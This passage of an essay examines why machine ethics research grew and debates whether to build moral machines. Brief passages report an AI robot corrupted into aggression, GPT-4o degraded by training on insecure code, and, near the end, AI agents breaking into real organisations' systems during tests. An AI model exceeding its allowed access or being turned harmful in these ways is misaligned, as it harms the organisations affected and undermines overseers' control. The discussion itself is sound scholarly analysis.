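Funders risk their own money, so their purposes are somewhat better evidence. The Swiss defence department partly funded the 2020 survey through its centre for drones and robotics. The US Navy's grant for moral competence in robots was worth roughly fourteen times as much a year as the two projects clearly about ethics in the Future of Life Institute's first funding round combined. The gap would be smaller if research on learning human preferences were also counted.

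Some of the funding has little to do with weapons or superintelligence. For example, the German computing institute OFFIS lists *Trends and challenges in machine ethics* (Krah and Tröschel, 2026), an updated survey of implementations, under a project on transforming Lower Saxony's energy system.

Expectations of AI progress have motivated some funders and employers. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the ETHICS dataset in 2020, and Demis Hassabis has linked the need for philosophers to AGI and superintelligence. These examples fit the common explanation that such expectations caused the field's growth, but they come late in its history.

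### The rival explanations

Each explanation of the growth predicts something different, at least in principle:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter forecasts | Scholars enter the field after they begin to expect advanced AI sooner | The same scholars' forecasts and publications over many years |
| Machines that act unsupervised | Papers follow new kinds of machine and discuss them | Yearly counts for cars, drones and care robots, set against their dates of introduction |
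| Military and company money | Papers follow grants and hiring, and decline when the money stops | Applicants who won money compared with those who just missed it |
| Controversy over bias | Growth in work on fairness, with little effect on machine ethics | Separate counts for the two subjects |
| Rising capabilities | Forecasts and papers move together, though neither causes the other | Events that change forecasts without changing capabilities |

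Machine autonomy best explains the early growth. Armed drones, care robots and experimental driverless cars were attracting attention by 2013. The five most cited documents in Tyagi and Bhatnagar's collection are about service robots, lethal military robots, an artificial hand, government AI policy and care robots, and none is mainly about superintelligence.

But autonomy doesn't explain everything. Nearly three quarters of the papers on implemented systems proposed a general method without naming a particular use, whereas scholars responding to driverless cars would presumably write about cars. Roboethics also declined after its peak in 2019, although driverless taxis were just beginning to carry the public. Perhaps some researchers had started to call the same work AI ethics or alignment, which would look like a decline in one field and growth in another. Vishwanath and colleagues note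 that the boundaries between these fields are imprecise.

Funding had some effect, though it is easy to exaggerate. Bertram Malle and Selmer Bringsjord, who both worked on the Navy project, each co-wrote one of the ten 2017 papers on implemented systems. Neither wrote any of the other eight, and both might have done similar work without the Navy. The Future of Life Institute's first grant round would allow a fairer test, because most applicants received nothing. If the teams that narrowly missed out published almost as much on machine morality as the winners, the grants did little to increase research on the subject.

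Controversy over bias is a strong explanation for the growth of AI ethics. Prates and colleagues mention two well-known cases, in which Google's photo software labelled dark-skinned people as gorillas and a program seemed biased against black prisoners. Such cases raise questions about training data and about the companies and courts that use AI, even when no machine is making moral decisions. Zhong and colleagues explicitly left fairness and bias out of their survey. The controversy therefore probably accounts for much of the growth in the widest counts and very little in the narrowest ones.

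A common cause is the explanation hardest to distinguish from an effect of the forecasts. Suppose a new model impresses both an AI researcher, who moves a forecast from 2060 to 2045, and a philosopher, who begins a paper on the model's moral advice. The forecast and the paper will appear in the same year even if the philosopher never thinks about 2045. If this happened with thousands of people, forecasts and publications would be strongly correlated even if neither affected the other.

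New AI capabilities can give researchers tools as well as motives. Vishwanath and colleagues link recent interest in reinforcement learning to its success in training programs to play computer games at a human level. Once the method worked, researchers could use it to train ethical behaviour in simple simulated worlds. In one task, a program has to learn to play a vegan version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. Such work does not seem to depend on expecting AGI soon.

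To separate the two, researchers would need an event that changed expectations but not capabilities. Bostrom's book is probably the best candidate, because it contained arguments and no new technology. But it appeared in the same year as the Navy grant, when driverless cars were also in the news, so a yearly count wouldn't be enough. Comparing authors who cited the book with similar authors who didn't could help.

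Citations in a neighbouring field suggest that the book did matter. *Superintelligence* was one of 294 publications that Harris and Anthis identified, but by 2020 it had received 2,513 of their 8,505 citations, or about 30%. Many of the book's citations must have come from people writing about other subjects, so they measure its general influence better than its effect on research about machines' moral status.

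In *The History of AI Rights Research*, Harris (2022) tried to explain why that neighbouring field grew. He thought the growth reflected wider trends in academic research, and that influential publications, the gradual spread of AI and robots, and news events may also have encouraged it. He did not list forecasts that highly intelligent AI would arrive sooner, although a book like Bostrom's could have contributed partly by changing what readers expected. Harris worked mostly by reading and tracing references, so his explanations are informed hypotheses, not measured effects.

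On this evidence, forecasts that highly intelligent AI would arrive sooner explain little of the growth before 2016, for which machine autonomy is a better explanation. They may explain a fair amount of the hiring and funding since 2022, but nobody yet knows how much of that would have happened anyway because of what the models could already do.

An easy next step would be to apply one of Harris's methods to papers on machine ethics. He searched the full texts of 270 publications for particular names and phrases, and found "science fiction" in 37% of them and Asimov in 26%. A similar search could compare how often "superintelligence" and "AGI" appear each year with how often "drone", "driverless" and "care robot" do. A mention of superintelligence wouldn't show that it motivated the paper, since authors also cite ideas they reject. But if "superintelligence" and "AGI" stayed rare while the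 field was growing fastest, it would be very difficult to argue that forecasts had driven the growth.

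## Is the expectation of highly intelligent AI a good reason to study robot morality?

The expectation of highly intelligent AI can be a good reason to study robot morality even if few researchers have studied it for that reason. The usual argument is that moral questions take a long time to work out and highly intelligent machines may arrive first, so the work should start early. This argument supports studying how machines should behave more than it supports building machines that make moral decisions, which some critics think is a mistake however intelligent the machines become.

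*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate answers to critics of the field. One contributor, the philosopher Erica Neely, admitted that true artificial intelligence was still some distance away, but thought it unwise to wait for it before considering the moral questions it would raise. Neely observed that people tend to create things first and only later ask whether they should have.

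Formosa and Ryan made this argument in only one sentence of *Making Moral Machines*, the fullest defence of the field. They suggested that it may be prudent to create artificial moral agents before AGI, so that AGI has ethical constraints built in, but based their case on driverless cars and care robots instead. Alan Winfield, another contributor to the 2019 answers, thought full ethical agents were so distant that they were only of theoretical interest, but he valued the research as much as Neely did.

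### How much time is there?

A 15-year research programme that starts in 2026 would end in 2041. AI Impacts' most recent median forecast for high-level machine intelligence is 2042, which gives the programme about an even chance of finishing first. If the machines arrive in 2029, it will finish 12 years late. Portfolio notes that the arrival date determines how long society, regulators and developers have to solve safety problems. They may have less time than the median suggests, since Todd found that most forecasters had recently underestimated progress.

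A shorter timeline makes the work more urgent, but it also changes which work is worth doing. Compare two plans, with invented values. One is a 15-year programme worth 100 points, which produces nothing useful until it is complete. The other is a series of five three-year projects worth 12 points each, or 60 in total, because quick work leaves out the hardest questions. Assume that research counts only if it is complete before the machine arrives, and that the machine is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't already. If the median wait is m years, work that ends after t years has a 0.5^(t/m) chance of being in time. The expected points are:

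| Median arrival | One 15-year programme | Five three-year projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 3 | 12 |
| 2035 | 31 | 32 |
| 2042 | 52 | 41 |

The long programme is better than the short projects if the median arrival date for highly intelligent AI is 2042, about as good if it is 2035, and worse if it is 2029. Anyone who shares the short timelines of Lifland and colleagues should probably prefer quick, partial results. For example, a test of whether a model notices a neglected care home resident might take a year or two to develop, whereas a defensible way of combining the values of everyone on Earth might take decades.

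The calculation is too strict in treating the machine's arrival as an absolute deadline. If people can still correct a machine after it arrives, research that ends in 2041 will be useful for a machine built in 2029. The research must finish before the machine arrives only if early mistakes become permanent, as the writers who expected superintelligence feared.

Researchers who start early also risk studying the wrong kind of machine. The Andersons gave MedEthEx its moral concepts by hand, a step that language models later made unnecessary. Wallach and Allen's hybrid approach has stayed more relevant, since Anthropic's training of Claude resembles it. So starting early makes more sense for questions that don't depend on how the machine works, such as when it should override a patient's wishes.

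### Should anyone build moral machines?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined seven reasons for building artificial moral agents and rejected them all. They used the term for machines that reason morally without a person's input and consider more than safety.

The critics first disputed the claim that such machines are inevitable. They accepted that robots will certainly enter hospitals and armies, but argued that people needn't give them moral decisions to make. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is having a heart attack, while a human operator decides what to do. Therapy dogs work among vulnerable people, and nobody expects them to reason about ethics. The philosopher Fabio Fossa replied that Corti only supports a person. If a company automated the whole call centre, the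 software would take over the operator's moral work. Society could forbid this, but Fossa thought it naive to expect that decision to rest on purely moral considerations. Winfield sided with the critics on this point.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argued that safe machines are enough. A lift door has a sensor, a lawnmower has a guard, and nobody normally uses a chainsaw in a nursery. If the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should build safe robots and call them safe, because the word "moral" invites people to believe that a robot cares about them. Formosa and Ryan answered that safety leaves some decisions open:

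- A safe robot won't push anyone into a river, but it won't pull anyone out either.
- A robot triage nurse with too little medicine has to choose between patients.
- A robot concerned only with safety would press a patient to take a drug that the patient has a right to refuse.

Even then, they thought a machine should decide only when asking a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. A toaster, for example, never meets these conditions. This seems a good answer, though it applies to far fewer machines than some of the field's supporters had in mind.

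Another reason for moral machines is that complex machines behave unpredictably. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommended restricting where such machines operate. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but this does no harm because it can only play Go. Robbins later called the general method "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, does its work inside a box, so it can't hit anyone. Formosa and Ryan objected that enveloping driverless cars would require special roads without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. People elsewhere would still be exposed to cars with human drivers, which may be more dangerous than driverless ones.

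The expectation of highly intelligent AI matters most to this part of the dispute. Lifts and dishwashers have one job, but Neely pointed out that an AGI would face all sorts of situations, and that a person could not practically intervene in each one. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas similarly argued that a care robot can follow rules of the form "if these are the facts, do this" without representing any moral principle, but a machine that could learn about any subject and move around freely would have to judge possible harms for itself. The more general a machine is, the harder it is to confine it without making it less useful. This argument depends on generality rather than on a date, so it already applies to the AI agents of 2026, which can do many kinds of work, though they don't match people at all of them.

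The critics had a stronger argument about public trust. They found it inconsistent to say both that robots need morality because they are unpredictable and that morality will make people trust them. Formosa and Ryan largely conceded this. A simple bomb is more predictable than one that may not explode if it detects a child, and a moral care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for the patient's own good. Formosa and Ryan concluded that trust was a reason neither for nor against building moral machines.

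On misuse, van Wynsberghe and Robbins used the same example as Allen, a car with a breathalyser. They imagined a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to escape a violent partner, and doubted that anyone knows how to program the car for that. Formosa and Ryan replied that an ordinary breathalyser lock would also stop her from driving, whatever her situation.

The critics' other example was an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Neely thought that whether the robot should bring it depended on the robot's purpose. If the person has accepted a care robot to look after their health, it should probably refuse. A robot that serves only as an extra pair of hands should fetch the wine, just as a mechanical grabber picks up whatever its user reaches for. But a patient in palliative care may reasonably want the drink, and Neely thought a care robot would be better if it could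 consider such circumstances.

Some researchers hope that machines will reason about morality better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that nobody could confirm this without already knowing the moral truth, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Adam Poulsen compared the worry about losing this skill to Socrates' fear that writing would destroy memory, and Neely remarked that people don't give all their arithmetic to calculators. Neely's comparison is not very reassuring, since many people who own a calculator do stop practising arithmetic. Formosa and Ryan took the worry more seriously and advised caution about handing over care work in particular.

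The last reason was that building moral machines teaches people about morality. The critics doubted this, because people's moral judgments depend heavily on emotion and circumstance, which ethical theories leave out. In support, Formosa and Ryan cited the principle that the Andersons had extracted from ethicists' judgments with MedEthEx. Winfield also thought his dithering robot had taught him that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people. None of this depends on expecting highly intelligent AI.

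Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommended a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, partly so that academics could study the issues first. So even these critics weren't against research on robot morality. In 2019 Winfield called their proposal premature because commercial development hadn't started. By late 2026 a moratorium would have meant withdrawing models that many people already used, such as Claude.

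### Failure, corruption and blame

Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup, Karina Vold and Adrian Weller were more sympathetic to the field. In "Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics" (2019), they found good initial reasons to pursue it but warned that a moral machine could fail, or that someone could turn it into an immoral one. They also warned that it could spread one set of values at the expense of others and weaken people's own sense of moral responsibility.

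Winfield and Vanderelst turned a robot aggressive by changing less than one line of its code, which supports the warning about corruption. Ordinary robots can be hacked too, but Winfield considered moral machines unusually vulnerable because a few lines of code held all their ethical rules. A language model's values aren't stored in a few lines, but training GPT-4o on insecure code made its behavior worse in general. The risk of corruption grows with a machine's abilities, so the prospect of highly intelligent AI is a reason both to give machines good values and to worry about relying on them.

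Conflicts of value are harder to avoid in a general-purpose machine. The Andersons would not let a machine act by itself where there is no consensus about the right behaviour. Formosa and Ryan answered that people constantly have to act despite disagreement, and that all plausible moral theories agree on some things, such as that killing for fun is wrong. The Andersons' rule is safer and works well for a medication reminder, but a system that talks to millions of people about their families, religion and politics could hardly follow it without refusing many ordinary requests.

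As for responsibility, people tend to blame robots, which may let the manufacturer escape blame. Formosa and Ryan saw this as a practical problem for law and convention. A dog's owner can be responsible for the dog's actions without controlling each one. Likewise, everyone who uses a driverless car could pay a compulsory tax or insurance premium to cover the harm such cars cause. They admitted that this would not satisfy victims who want a particular person punished.

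In war, an insurance scheme looks much less adequate. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that responsibility is a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to those they harm. She thinks work on "responsible AI" is largely about whether a weapon complies with the law. She considers that work important, but says that what is lawful isn't always ethical. She would rather ask whether present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future.

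Arkin's ethical governor could enforce the laws of war perfectly without helping to answer that question. It might even make the answer worse, if governments go to war more readily once their weapons seem clean. If Schwarz is right, research on military robots should be mainly about the people who buy and use them, regardless of the forecasts. One could reply that armies will use these weapons anyway, and that weapons that comply with the law will kill fewer civilians than those that don't. Formosa and Ryan accepted that concerns about military robots were a reason either to ban them or to think very carefully before using them.

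### Machines whose moral standing people would dispute

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a different reason for restraint. He expects that within five to 30 years an AI system may say it is conscious. Millions of people would believe it, millions of others would think it a trick, and nobody could tell who was right. According to UCR Magazine's *Does AI Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), he considers humanity "as morally and socially unready as medieval physics was for space travel".

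Either choice could be a serious mistake. If people treat such a machine as property and it has feelings, they may be enslaving it. If they treat it as a person and it has none, they may sacrifice real human interests for nothing. Laws that count individuals, such as those on voting, also don't fit a system that can copy itself a thousand times and then merge again, which no human can do.

Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Mara Garza therefore proposed the "design policy of the excluded middle", which says that developers should build only machines that clearly have the moral standing of a person or clearly lack it, and avoid the disputed cases in between. The policy also addresses the problem of lead time, by delaying the disputed machines rather than speeding up the research.

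Formosa and Ryan rejected a related argument, that people shouldn't create machines that might suffer. They argued that babies can suffer too, and that this is a reason to treat babies well, not to stop having them. But nobody doubts that babies matter, whereas Schwitzgebel's worry is about machines whose moral standing is in doubt. A stronger objection to his policy is that people may disagree about which machines have a disputed moral standing. If experts know as little about consciousness as he thinks, a cautious developer might have to stop building conversational AI altogether, while a careless one could insist that its own system was clearly just a tool.

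### Does attention to future machines displace attention to present harms?

Critics of forecasts often say that worrying about future machines distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as invading privacy or treating job applicants unfairly. The dispute became bitter in 2023. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes rival factions promoting their own views, often without acknowledging any alternative, and warns that lawmakers could therefore miss the real consequences of their choices.

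One version of the objection is that the vision of AI itself attracts money. Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term was marketing from the beginning, and that McCarthy and his colleagues used it in 1955 to present a varied set of problems to a funder. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) argued in *How AI Fails Us* that the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people is unproductive. They thought it directs effort towards imitating people instead of helping them cooperate, and gives too much power to an engineering elite. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that researchers dispute even the ideas of intelligence and generality that AGI combines. These accounts of how a vision can steer a field are plausible, but they don't measure how much attention other topics lost.

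The most direct evidence is about the public, and it goes against the objection. In "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms", Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

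Experts also seem able to worry about both existing problems and self-improving AI. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study in which 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%, all of which are already problems to some extent. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% of researchers thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, but Playtech reports that most respondents thought the main dangers were how people use AI and how it affects society.

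People can worry about both future AI and present harms, but a funder who spends a dollar on one can't spend it on the other. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens suggested that the billions it might take to develop moral machines could do more good in health care or education. Formosa and Ryan replied that people don't normally expect a research field to prove that it is the best possible use of money. That is a fair defense of machine ethics as a field, but it doesn't help a foundation choose between two applications. The best test of this trade-off would be whether funders who began to support work on future AI then cut their grants for work on present harms.

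Machine ethics is probably not to blame in any case. Poulsen and colleagues described it as much smaller than the other branch of AI ethics, which is about how people design and use AI. Much of machine ethics also concerns machines that already exist. The objection applies better to research on what a superintelligence should value, which would not have helped Elaine Herzberg, the woman killed by Uber's test car.

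### What if institutions set the pace?

People who expect rapid progress in AI needn't conclude that machine morality is the most urgent subject. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will. They disagree both with those who believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and with those who want technology to fit existing institutions exactly as they are.

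Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. Many people don't consider the problem further, either because they assume that superintelligence will somehow cure everything or because they are content to have found the obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether regulators could speed up testing without making it less safe.

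If they are right, the lead-time calculation should also include the time that adoption takes. Suppose the machine arrives in 2029 but hospitals, courts and armies take 12 years to adopt it widely. A research programme that ends in 2041 would then finish just in time to influence how most people encounter it. Researchers could also learn from the first users' mistakes, as Hanson expected in his debate with Yudkowsky.

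In their view, moral machines are also only one defence among several. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and some will come from developers who gave them no moral training or from people who removed it. Making one model behave well can't protect anyone from a badly behaved model that someone else runs. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. For a hospital, this might mean secure records, staff who can work without the software and a clear rule about who may overrule it.

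The difference comes from how people think of AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and objects to treating it as a separate species. People who see AI as a new species will naturally ask what values it should have, while people who see it as more like electricity will first ask who controls it and who pays when it does damage.

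However, slow institutions offer little protection against a single agent that can act at once. When Claude and OpenAI's agents broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026, no organisation had to adopt anything first. Better security might have kept the agents out, and they might not have tried to break in if the models had better judgment. Organisations can improve their security this year without waiting for philosophers to agree, but only the developers can change what the models try to do.
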